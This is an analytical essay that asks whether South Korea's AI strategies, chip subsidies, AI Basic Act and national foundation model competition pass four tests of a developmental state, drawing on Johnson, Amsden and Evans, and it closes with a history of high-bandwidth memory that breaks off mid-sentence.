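# South Korea's AI strategies and AI Basic Act as developmental-state policy

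## What a developmental state is, and whether Korea still is one

Since its 2019 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, South Korea's government has tried to build a domestic AI industry through plans, public spending and laws. The National Assembly passed the main law, the AI Basic Act (in full, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust), on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) both enforces the Act and promotes the AI industry.

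The way Korea got rich is one explanation for this arrangement and for the weight the Act gives to industry. From the early 1960s, its government put economic growth ahead of almost everything else and steered private firms into industries that officials chose. Political scientists call a state like this a developmental state. They disagree about whether Korea still is one, partly because they define the term differently.

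### Where the concept comes from

*Developmental States* (Haggard 2018) recounts how scholars came up with the concept to explain why several East Asian countries grew so fast after the Second World War. The founding text, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), argued that Japan's growth couldn't be understood without the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which planned and guided it. Johnson distinguished states by the purpose of their intervention, since every state intervenes in its economy, whether to arm itself, protect consumers or break up monopolies. In his account, a regulatory state such as the United States sets the rules of competition and leaves the outcome to firms, while a developmental state decides on outcomes, including which industries the country should have.

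Johnson later extended the account to Korea and Taiwan. The model in his *Political institutions and economic performance* has four elements: a stable elite that resists political demands harmful to growth, cooperation between government and business under a pilot planning agency, heavy spending on education and a fairly equal spread of the gains from growth, and government intervention that works through prices.

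Korea, India, Turkey and Brazil all industrialised late, with borrowed technology and heavy subsidies to firms, but Korea did much better than most of the others. In *Asia's Next Giant*, the economist Alice Amsden (1989) argued that this was because Korean subsidies came with conditions, while those in the less successful countries were mostly giveaways. The Korean government gave firms cheap credit and protection, and in return it demanded measurable performance, especially exports. Amsden called this principle reciprocity.

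Johnson wanted the state to intervene in ways that respect the price mechanism, while Amsden thought Korea grew because its government deliberately set important prices "wrong", above all the price of credit. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in both accounts private firms own most of the factories and keep the profits, and the state mainly works by changing which investments are profitable.

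In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how Brazil, India and Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He put Korea near the developmental end of a range and Zaire, where the state took what it could and gave nothing back, at the other end. Embedded autonomy is his term for a bureaucracy that is coherent enough to have its own aims and also has close links to the firms it wants to influence. It needs both because officials don't know what firms can do without contacts in industry, and they end up giving firms whatever they ask for if they lack independence.

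### Korea under Park Chung-hee

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979. Within months of the coup, his government created Korea's pilot agency, the Economic Planning Board, which drew up five-year plans and controlled the budget. Its minister soon also held the rank of deputy prime minister. If a firm departed from the plans, officials could change its incentives or pressure it directly.

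Their main lever was credit. Park nationalised the banks almost at once. Amsden's essay *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) describes the resulting system. On the informal "curb" market, where supply and demand set interest rates, borrowers paid real interest of 15 to 20 percent. Important firms could borrow from the banks at about a quarter of that rate. The most favoured firms in targeted industries got foreign loans at negative real rates, meaning that inflation was higher than the interest rate. Korean firms raised around 80 percent of their funds through loans, according to *Political institutions and economic performance*, whereas American firms financed more than half of their needs internally. A businessman who fell out with the government could lose his credit and face a tax inspection.

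In return, firms had to export. Officials negotiated export targets with companies in nearly every industry and constantly pressed executives to meet them, even at politically well-connected firms. Export targets are useful because they are harder to fake than most other measures of performance. It is easier for a firm to persuade a friendly official that its factory is a success than to persuade foreign customers to buy its products.

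From 1973 to 1979 the government applied these methods to the heavy and chemical industry drive, a push into steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics, petrochemicals and non-ferrous metals. It limited how many firms could enter each industry so that plants would be large, but usually allowed at least two so that they would compete. Companies that took on a risky industry got licences in more lucrative ones. This is a large part of why the chaebol, the family-controlled business groups such as Samsung and Hyundai, grew so big and came to make so many unrelated things. Foreign loans financed most of the drive, yet Amsden found that foreign debt was about the same share of national output when the drive ended as when it began.

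The government also let firms fail. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s. When it went bankrupt in the 1970s, the government, acting as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo. The largest cement producer of the 1970s also failed after committing to an old technology. Amsden acknowledges that the companies that took over failed businesses usually belonged to friends of the government, but she argues that these companies had to perform too. She supports this with case studies of about thirty-five enterprises, which she judged on their production and operations management.

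Those case studies are good evidence that favoured firms performed well, but weaker evidence that discipline was the reason. Johnson's *Political institutions and economic performance* concedes that anyone who treats deliberate government policy as the cause of growth may be overlooking other causes, longer trends or luck. He replied that most of the other supposed causes were also present in countries that grew far more slowly.

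### Four tests

These texts yield four tests that one can apply to a government today.

1. Growth is the overriding aim. A state passes if growth usually wins when it collides with another public goal, such as safety, privacy or fair competition. Praise for growth in a strategy document proves very little, because every government praises growth.
2. A pilot agency sets industrial priorities and gets the other ministries to follow them. A committee that staples together the ministries' existing projects doesn't count.
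3. Officials have embedded autonomy. They work closely with firms and can still refuse them, so the evidence has to include some decision that the favoured firms disliked.
4. Support is selective and follows reciprocity. There has to be a chosen recipient and a measurable target, and a recipient that misses the target has to lose something.

The list leaves out Johnson's point about education and equality because most rich countries educate nearly everyone, so the point no longer distinguishes developmental states from others.

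The fourth test best distinguishes a developmental state from a state that merely has an industrial policy. Any government can subsidise chip factories or fund AI research. India and Turkey had industrial policies throughout the period that Amsden studied, but in her view they lacked discipline over the firms that received the money. If Korea now spends heavily on AI but never takes anything back, it looks more like her unsuccessful cases than like Park's Korea.

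The governments of Park and his immediate successor were friendly to business but regulated it heavily. Officials decided who could enter an industry and how much they could build. At the end of 1986 the government still controlled the prices of as many as 110 commodities, including coffee, steel, televisions and nylon stockings. Under a law from the 1960s, anyone who illegally moved a million dollars or more out of the country faced at least ten years in prison and possibly death. So lifting rules from AI firms is not in itself a return to the methods of the 1970s.

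But the old state was selective about what it regulated. It was strict about investment, prices and capital, where this served growth, and much less interested in protecting people from the side effects. Amsden's essay in The American Prospect lists repressed labour, badly exploited women workers and extreme pollution among the model's harms. If developmental habits have shaped Korea's AI law, one should expect to find the same imbalance in it rather than a general reluctance to regulate.

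### What changed in 1987 and 1997

In June 1987 mass protests forced the military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections. A wave of strikes followed, and the next year Korea established a Constitutional Court that could strike down laws. Johnson held that a developmental state needs an elite that can resist demands harmful to growth, but elected presidents have to answer to workers, consumers and small businesses as well as to exporters. He thought such states were normally authoritarian, mainly because authoritarian rule made them stable. Amsden thought a strong central authority was necessary but probably compatible with democracy. If she is right, the elections of 1987 did not by themselves end the developmental state.

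The state's means of directing industry weakened in the 1980s and 1990s. The government privatised the commercial banks in the 1980s, although it kept much of its control over their lending, and merged the Economic Planning Board into the finance ministry in 1994. During the Asian financial crisis in late 1997, foreign lenders stopped renewing their short-term loans to Korea, and the government had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. In exchange, it closed insolvent financial institutions, opened its markets much further to foreign investors and made the chaebol cut their debts. Daewoo, which had once received Shinjin and other failed firms from the state, collapsed in 1999.

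The crisis permanently weakened the state's power to direct the chaebol through bank loans. A chaebol that can pay for a factory out of its own profits, or by selling shares and bonds to foreigners, has less reason to fear an official who controls those loans. The state can still offer such a firm tax credits, land, electricity, research money and favourable rules, but it has mostly lost the power to ruin the firm by refusing it credit.

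### Four labels for today's Korea

Scholars have drawn different conclusions from these changes. Some call Korea post-developmental, a label used in the title of the geographer Jamie Doucette's book *The Postdevelopmental State* (reviewed in Choi 2025), whose subtitle refers to the dilemmas of "economic democratization". Scholars in this literature describe Korean governments since democratisation as reformers that try to reduce the economic power of the chaebol and give smaller firms a fair chance. On this account, growth through a few national champions is no longer an agreed goal, and politicians fight over it. If that is right, Korea fails the first test, or passes it only under some presidents.

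The entrepreneurial state is a related idea with more emphasis on technology. An entrepreneurial state moves away from the old model by investing in innovation before business sees the potential, and by involving small and medium-sized firms. *When old institutions pay off* (Yang and Yun, 2023) examines how this worked under President Moon Jae-in. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals used to make semiconductors. Moon's government responded with a campaign to make such materials at home, with small suppliers and large chipmakers working together, and raised the relevant subsidies from 1.1 trillion won (about $950 million) in 2019 to 2.6 trillion won in 2021.

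Some production shifted to Korea, but mainly to subsidiaries and established partners of the chaebol. The National Assembly's budget office found that 130 smaller firms had managed to produce materials and parts for chips, but that Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had bought almost nothing new from them. Yang and Yun partly blame the government, which wanted quick, visible results, and the quickest way to get them was its usual one, bargaining with a handful of large groups. They describe similar bargains under every recent administration, with presidents asking the chaebol for jobs and investment and the chaebol asking for tax cuts and looser regulation. Yang and Yun admit that the period was short and that there is no objective standard for how many small suppliers would have been enough.

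Their evidence is often taken to show that the old model survives, and it does show that the state and big business still have close ties. But there is little sign that the state still disciplines these firms. The chipmakers ignored a central aim of the policy, apparently without penalty, and the competition authority became more lenient toward the chaebol. A state that keeps its alliance with big business but loses its hold over it passes half of the third test and fails the fourth.

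A third view is that the state has changed its tools. *From Developmental State to Platform State*, a research note on Korean AI policy in *Asia Pacific Viewpoint*, describes a government that acts as a platform operator, supplying data, computing power and standards for private firms to build on. Its examples include the Data Dam, a programme to collect data for training AI, and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under temporary exemptions from the rules. The note calls the result a hybrid of state coordination and neoliberal methods. This description fits part of AI policy, but reciprocity is hard to apply to open data. If the government puts a dataset online for anyone to use, it hasn't selected a recipient and has nothing to withdraw. Reciprocity is easier to apply to computing power, which is scarce enough that someone has to decide who gets it.

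Eom and Chung, in *When the Korean developmental state meets the data economy*, look at some of the same kinds of programme and see a revival. They accept that democratisation and globalisation turned Korea from a developmental state into a regulatory one, but argue that it has been turning back since the mid-2010s to stay competitive in the digital economy. They point to national data strategies, public platforms for AI training data and a presidential committee that directs policy across ministries, and they compare the state's role as initiator and coordinator with its role in the 1960s and 1970s. This is decent evidence on the first two tests but bears little on the other two, because initiating and coordinating are not the same as disciplining, and Amsden thought the discipline was what set Korea apart.

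So the disagreement is partly about terminology. Scholars can agree on the facts about public data programmes and still differ over whether to call the government behind them a platform or a revived developmental state. The four tests are more useful here than the labels because a government can pass some and fail others.

### The argument about the AI Basic Act

Two more definitions are needed before the argument can be put exactly. Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm, with the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. A promotion-first law is one whose support for an industry is broader, earlier or better enforced than its protections against harm. The argument then has three premises:

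1. Korea's AI policy passes the four tests of a developmental state.
2. The AI Basic Act puts promotion before precaution.
3. Korea's developmental priorities are the reason it does.

The third premise is easy to take for granted, but it is the hardest to establish. Even if the other two are true, the Act could favour industry because companies lobbied well, because the United States pressed Korea over trade, or because legislators feared falling behind, as they do in other countries. If countries that were never developmental states have written similar laws, Korea's history explains less of the Act than it seems to. The premise would be much more plausible if the officials who set Korea's industrial priorities also shaped the Act and weakened particular protections for the sake of growth.

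## Government plans for AI and chips, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, three Korean presidents have announced plans for AI and semiconductors, with headline sums from about one trillion won to more than five hundred trillion. The sums are hard to compare because some are state spending, some are investments that companies said they would make, and one is a forecast. These differences matter for the four tests, because officials gain no power over a firm by adding its own investment plans to a government total.

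### The 2019 strategy

In December 2019, President Moon Jae-in's cabinet adopted the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Government of the Republic of Korea, 2019). Its 100 tasks include opening public data, founding AI graduate schools and giving small firms vouchers to buy AI services. The government's goals for 2030 were to raise Korean AI technology to 95 percent of the American level, up from 81.6 percent in 2018, and for AI to have an economic effect of "up to 455 trillion won". That amount is an estimate of what AI might add to the economy, based on work by the consultancy McKinsey and a Korean research institute. The government budgeted 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020, about 50 percent more than the year before.

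The plans for chips look most like old industrial policy. Korean firms had 58 percent of the world market for memory chips in 2018 but were much weaker in processors, and the government hoped to use their strength in memory to improve their position in processors. It planned to develop processing-in-memory chips, which do part of the calculation in the memory itself and so save some of the time and energy that ordinary computers use to move data between memory and processor. The planned budget for AI semiconductors from 2020 to 2029 was 1,009.6 billion won, with 488 billion from MSIT and 521.6 billion from the trade and industry ministry. By 2029 the chips were supposed to compute 25 times faster and use a thousandth of the power.

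This is selective support with a numerical target and a deadline. But the target applies to the programme as a whole, and the strategy names no firm that would lose money if the chips missed it. The strategy also slightly misjudged the technology. Korean memory did become essential to AI, but mainly as high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor that does the calculating.

The government adopted the principle "Approval first and Regulate later". It wanted to move AI from a positive list, under which a firm may do only what the rules name, to a negative list, under which a firm may do anything the rules don't forbid. In the meantime it would use regulatory sandboxes, which had already allowed 40 information-technology products and services by November 2019, on condition that they did not harm people's lives or safety. It also planned to let companies work inside a secured facility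 to develop an airport identification system, using 90 million items of facial data held by the Ministry of Justice. It outlined a framework law for the AI era that would foster the industry, set ethical standards and add "minimum protection measures" such as kill switches.

All this is better evidence on the first test than praise for growth, because it decides in advance who has to wait when a new product conflicts with an existing rule. The principle has also survived two changes of ruling party. In November 2026, the presidential AI committee agreed that ministries should clarify companies' existing obligations rather than add to them. It also agreed that they should legislate quickly against misuse once the danger to life, health or basic rights is real and existing laws can't deal with it, which is later than a precautionary approach would require.

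### The Digital New Deal

In July 2020, during the pandemic recession, Moon's government announced the Korean New Deal. The digital part had a budget of 58.2 trillion won up to 2025, including 44.8 trillion from the national treasury, and the government expected it to create 903,000 jobs. Its biggest AI project was the Data Dam, with a budget of 18.1 trillion won (15.5 trillion from the treasury) and a target of 389,000 jobs.

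The name "Data Dam" refers to the Hoover Dam. The government paid firms and institutions to collect, clean and label data, for example by marking the cars and pedestrians in street images. It then released the data on public platforms, where other companies could use it to train AI. Labelling requires many workers but little training, which suited a government that wanted to create jobs quickly.

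The Data Dam is a poor example of developmental discipline. Its job target measured employment, so a project could meet it while producing datasets that no company wanted. Under Park Chung-hee, an exporter had to sell something to meet its target. The Data Dam's targets also outlasted the government that set them. Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and Yoon Suk Yeol dropped the New Deal as a programme after he took office in 2022, so the government that had set the 2025 targets was no longer in power to be held accountable for them.

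### The K-Semiconductor Belt

Government support for chips continued after the change of president. Moon announced the K-Semiconductor Belt Strategy in May 2021 at Samsung's plant in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. The belt links mostly existing sites that roughly form a K on a map. Chip designers cluster in Pangyo, near the capital. The large factories run south through Giheung, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, with Icheon to the east and Cheongju further south. Yongin was to have a new cluster that included suppliers of materials and equipment. Packaging, the step in which finished chips are assembled and connected, is done around Cheonan and Onyang.

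The headline figure was 510 trillion won by 2030. All of it was investment that companies, 153 of them, said they would make. The state's share consisted of other things:

- tax credits of up to 40 to 50 percent of spending on research and 10 to 20 percent of spending on factories and equipment, with the higher rates for smaller firms;
- at least 1 trillion won in cheap loans for equipment;
- a guaranteed ten-year water supply for the Yongin and Pyeongtaek sites, and up to half the cost of new power lines.

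So the loan fund was about one five-hundredth of the headline figure. The tax credits were worth far more, but they give officials little control over firms. A firm earns a credit by investing and keeps it whether or not the factory does well. Park's officials could withhold a loan from a company that displeased them, but officials now can't withhold a credit that way. The total also doesn't separate out what Samsung and SK Hynix would have invested anyway. Both had to keep building factories to stay in the memory business, so construction in Gyeonggi Province would have continued without a strategy.

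Later governments made the credits more generous. For large chipmakers, the basic rate on new facilities rose to 15 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025. In early 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act for the semiconductor industry, which gave this support a firmer legal basis and a special account in the budget. The government proposed putting 2.6 trillion won into the account for 2027, according to Kim Hyun-dong (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑*. The chipmakers also badly wanted research staff exempted from the 52-hour limit on the working week, but the Assembly left this out of the act. This is a counterexample on the first test, because the Assembly kept a labour protection that conflicted with growth in the country's most important industry.

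### Lee Jae-myung's plans

President Lee took office in June 2025 and set out to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His government's AI Action Plan has nearly a hundred tasks, about as many as Moon's strategy, but it has far more funding.

The largest plan by funding is the National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025 to put 150 trillion won into AI, chips and other strategic industries over five years. Half is to come from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private finance, so the government can count on only the 75 trillion won from bonds. Because the fund lends and invests, it could restore some of the influence over credit that the state lost in the 1990s. It is likely to affect the large chaebol less than firms that have trouble raising money elsewhere.

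The chip boom raised tax revenue above its ten-year trend, and the government planned to put 162.3 trillion won of the excess into the Future Response Fund. Kim Hyun-dong describes the fund as both an investment fund and a reserve for leaner years. The opposition resisted, and the parties cut the fund's planned spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion before passing the budget on 2 December 2026, as Cho Jung-hoon (2026) reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*. Under Park, the state borrowed abroad to lend to manufacturers, but it now relies on their taxes to fund its industrial policy.

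The AI budget remained intact, and MSIT will have 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2027, as Kim Dong-won (2026) confirmed in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*. That is an 84.3 percent increase and makes up 57 percent of all government spending on AI, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. The largest item is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 processors in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Another 800 billion won will go to training data.

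The state had already been buying processors. Maru Kim (2026) traces two rounds of purchases in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* In 2025 MSIT chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to install 13,136 processors under a 1.46 trillion won programme, and in June 2026 it chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for another 9,704 at about 2.08 trillion won. The companies house and run the processors and in return keep some for their own business. Officials hand out these scarce, publicly funded processors, which gives them more leverage than a tax credit does.

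### The presidential committee

The second test is whether anyone coordinates all this. The candidate for pilot agency is the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body of ministers and experts from outside government. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the committee approved seven task forces for problems that no single ministry could solve. One has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the Action Plan that would prepare Korea for superintelligence. Another has until March to design security checks for AI and at least three scenarios for failures in data centres. A third must test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and Korean processors, build three services on them and deploy these at five or more sites. The other four cover data, culture, young people's careers and international cooperation.

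The committee also wants to influence legislation. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. The committee therefore adopted common principles, mainly to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It will monitor whether ministries follow these principles.

Deadlines and numbers make this more than a list of projects, but the committee seems to have less control over ministries than the Economic Planning Board had. It helps them apply its principles and checks on progress. As of the November meeting, it had yet to agree with them on staff and performance measures for the task forces. MSIT has most of the money and runs the model competition, and its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister, as the board's head was. Korea therefore passes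 the second test, but it splits the board's old functions, with the committee coordinating and MSIT spending.

### The foundation model competition

The best evidence on reciprocity comes from the Indigenous AI Foundation Model Project, which MSIT launched in June 2025 to develop Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The ministry wanted them to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to give several teams processors and data, evaluate them periodically, and drop the weakest until two remained. Moon's officials had outlined this format in the 2019 strategy as "Competitive R&D".

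Five teams entered, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (a games company's subsidiary) and the startup Upstage. They had to design and train their own models rather than build on foreign ones. In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score and Naver for breaking this rule. Naver's model processed images with a vision encoder whose trained weights came from Qwen, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and had chosen the outside encoder for compatibility, but the ministry held to its decision. The ministry then reopened a place. Naver did not reapply, and the place went to another startup, Motif Technologies.

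The ministry's decision went against Naver, one of the country's largest technology firms, as the third test requires. It is less clear that the ministry punished poor performance, because Naver broke a rule about where its technology came from, and a buyer choosing an AI service might not care about that rule. The rule can still be defended, because a country that wants to keep developing models if foreign ones become unavailable needs engineers who can build every part.

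The second evaluation, in August, is more revealing. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, gives the scoring:

| Component | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Motif finished last and lost its place, although its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark that counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. If the ministry converted these scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG added only 4 points out of 100, which low marks for usefulness could easily offset. The ministry gave roughly this explanation. It would not publish each team's marks, one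 of the requests in Motif's objection.

The foreign benchmark is the closest equivalent here to Park's export targets, and the team that did best on it was the one that lost. The result can be defended on the grounds that developers can tune a model to a benchmark, and that exports also tested whether customers wanted the product. However, Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting in this case, and if customer demand matters, the ministry should have given customers more say. The members of the public on the user panel, who numbered 185 in the end, controlled 10 points and did not change the outcome.

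The three survivors each got the use of about 1,000 more processors for six months, worth some 40 billion won. A team that fails therefore loses something measurable, and Korea passes the fourth test more clearly here than in any of its other AI plans. The relative ranking weakens that pass, since two teams will win even if neither comes near 95 percent. So do the ministry's continuing changes to the contest. Yoo Sun-hee (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?*, describes repeated changes to the selection format and criteria, and an official told Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, that the ministry was working out the third round's criteria in consultation with the competing firms. Some consultation is sensible, since the firms know a lot about evaluating models, but it is odd for competitors to help set the criteria they will be judged by.

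By then the ministry had doubts about the whole design. Bae said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The project continues, with the third round running until the end of January 2027. In mid-February the ministry will pick two winners and support them until the end of 2027.

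The sovereign model project will no longer be the main effort. MSIT is adding a separate frontier AI project with about 4.7 trillion won, nearly forty times the value of the processors that the three teams share in the current round of the older contest. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*, reports that applications were to open as soon as the budget passed, before the older contest had finished. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies and suggested aiming for the level of China's top open models instead. The older contest's two winners may get some priority but are not guaranteed a place, and firms that never entered it can apply. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that anyone will use the older project's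 models once a better Korean one exists. If he is right, winning the older contest will have become less valuable while firms were still competing in it, and firms will have less reason to take the next set of targets seriously.

### Who controls what the public pays for

Maru Kim objects that the public finances Korea's AI strategy while private operators and foreign suppliers keep much of the control. His main example is the national AI computing centre. The government first planned for public institutions to hold 51 percent of the company that would build it. After two tenders failed to produce a viable bidder, the government cut the public share below 30 percent and loosened the requirement to install Korean processors. A consortium led by Samsung SDS then became the only bidder. Under the agreements of May 2026, Samsung SDS holds 30 percent, public institutions 29 percent and other private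 investors the rest.

Private investors are putting in 284 billion of the initial 400 billion won, so this is a weak example of the public paying. It is very strong evidence about state power, however, because investors refused the government's terms twice and the government changed them. Kim points out that the shareholder agreements may still contain protections for the public, such as a veto over certain decisions or a reserved share of capacity for universities and startups, but the parties have not published the agreements in full.

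The processor purchases fit the complaint better. Across both rounds, the operating companies keep about 6,000 of the 22,840 processors for themselves. Their share rose from a fifth to a third, although the state kept all of the most advanced processors in the second round. Naver Cloud won a part in that round five months after the ministry removed it from the model competition. This may not be improper, since few Korean companies can run data centres of that size, but it means that failing in one programme did Naver little harm elsewhere. The public's rights in the finished models also vary. SK Telecom lets anyone modify and redistribute its A.X K1, while a company needs a separate agreement with LG to sell an adapted version of K-EXAONE.

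South Korea depends on foreign suppliers, and more than four fifths of the money for the frontier project is for Nvidia-class processors. Park's Korea depended on foreign suppliers too, so this doesn't count against calling the policy developmental. The state's power to make Korean firms learn to do without the imports made the difference then. Today's equivalent would be getting firms to develop Korean processors. On these, the government has so far relaxed its demands on the computing centre and asked a task force for ten tested combinations.

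On the third test, officials are close to the firms and can refuse an individual firm, but they have trouble imposing terms on the large firms as a group. The frontier project will show whether they can do better as shareholders. The state will invest its 4.7 trillion won as equity, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. Companies have to match the state's investment with private money, as Nam (2026) explains in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. As of October, Ryu had not decided who would lead the venture or whether to admit foreign investors.

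## High-bandwidth memory and the state's part in it

Korea's biggest success in AI so far is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, and they are also the two Korean companies that least need the state's money. The state did a lot to build the industry they grew out of, and SK Hynix probably wouldn't exist without it, but SK Hynix decided on its own to make HBM.

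### How HBM works

An AI processor can calculate much faster than it can read the numbers it needs from memory. When a language model writes, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, again for every token (a word or part of a word). If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and each takes up one byte, the processor has to read 100 gigabytes per token. With memory that delivers 2 terabytes per second, this takes a twentieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 20 tokens per second, however fast the processor can calculate. Serving many users at once helps, because the processor can read the weights once for all of them, but it also has to read stored data about each user's conversation.

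DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. In an ordinary server it comes on modules several centimetres from the processor, with 64 data lines each. Adding thousands more lines at that distance would take too much space and energy. HBM makers instead thin the DRAM dies (bare pieces of silicon) and stack eight or more of them on a base die that handles communication. They connect the dies with through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes running vertically through the silicon. The stack sits millimetres from the processor on a layer of very fine wiring, which has room for far more data lines.

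A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data lines that each carry 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second. An ordinary DDR5 module, with 64 lines at 6.4 gigabits per second, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second, a fortieth as much. Most of the difference comes from the number of lines, since each HBM4 line is only 25 percent faster.

Nvidia's Rubin processor uses eight stacks, which would give it about 16 terabytes per second at that speed. A full rack has 72 processors, or 576 stacks. Nvidia now ships over 1,000 racks a month, or about 576,000 stacks, as Park Ji-eun (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

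Taller stacks hold more data but are harder to make, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of being sound, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would work. In August 2026 Nvidia was considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for its next processor, partly because it could get more of the shorter stacks, according to *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나* (Kwon Seo-a, 2026).

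### The market in 2026

Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares of revenue:

| Company | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron (US) | 21% | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may have taken the lead since then. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, as Kwon Seo-a (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its HBM.

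Nvidia is the most important buyer, and both Korean firms supply it. Asia Business Daily reported in 2025 that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, bought almost all its 12-layer HBM3E (the previous generation) from Samsung. Buyers now compete for supply years in advance. SK Hynix has long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 major customers. Dong Jing (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that these agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that its managers told investors its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029.

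HBM brings in a small share of DRAM revenue, though it gets most of the attention. Bernstein's estimates put the two Korean firms' combined HBM revenue at about $16 billion in a quarter when worldwide DRAM sales were close to $200 billion. Ifeng's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) cites Counterpoint's finding that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year while its share of the DRAM market fell, because revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster. HBM contributed to that growth. It is made on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM and pushes up prices, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*.

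The effect on Korean trade is large. Chip exports reached $62.98 billion in November 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier and 51.8 percent of all exports, according to trade ministry figures in Park Ji-eun's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). Other exports also rose, by 35 percent.

### How SK Hynix took the lead

SK Hynix developed the first HBM with AMD and announced it in 2013. AMD put it into a graphics card in 2015, but HBM was expensive and few customers wanted it. Samsung moved ahead with the second generation in 2016, then reportedly cut back its HBM work around 2019 because the market looked too small. SK Hynix continued its HBM work and changed how it joined the stacked chips, filling the gaps between them with a liquid compound that hardens and carries heat away, while Samsung pressed a film between each pair.

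In 2022, SK Hynix began supplying HBM3 for Nvidia's H100 processor, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and demand for the H100 took off. The financial benefit came later. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 because of a slump in ordinary memory, then made a record profit of 7 trillion won a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

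Samsung spent more than a year trying to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's quality tests. It replaced the head of its chip business in May 2024 and publicly apologised for its results that October. By October 2025 it was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). For HBM4 it took a bigger technical risk, combining a newer DRAM process with a base die from its own contract chipmaking business.

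That risk paid off when Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February 2026, while SK Hynix had trouble with the timing of data signals and had to wait longer for customer approval. But SK Hynix could move some of its idle capacity to ordinary DRAM, which had become so profitable that losing HBM share hardly hurt the company.

### How much the state contributed

The best evidence for the state's part comes from three joint projects that ran from 1986 to 1993. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) had all entered the memory business by the 1980s, behind American and Japanese firms. ETRI, a government research institute, led them in developing successive generations of DRAM. It chose the participants and allocated the budget, and the state paid 181 billion of the 473 billion won that the projects cost. By the third project, Korea was ahead of its foreign rivals. Although the firms paid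 more than 60 percent of the cost, officials worked closely with them toward a definite technical goal.

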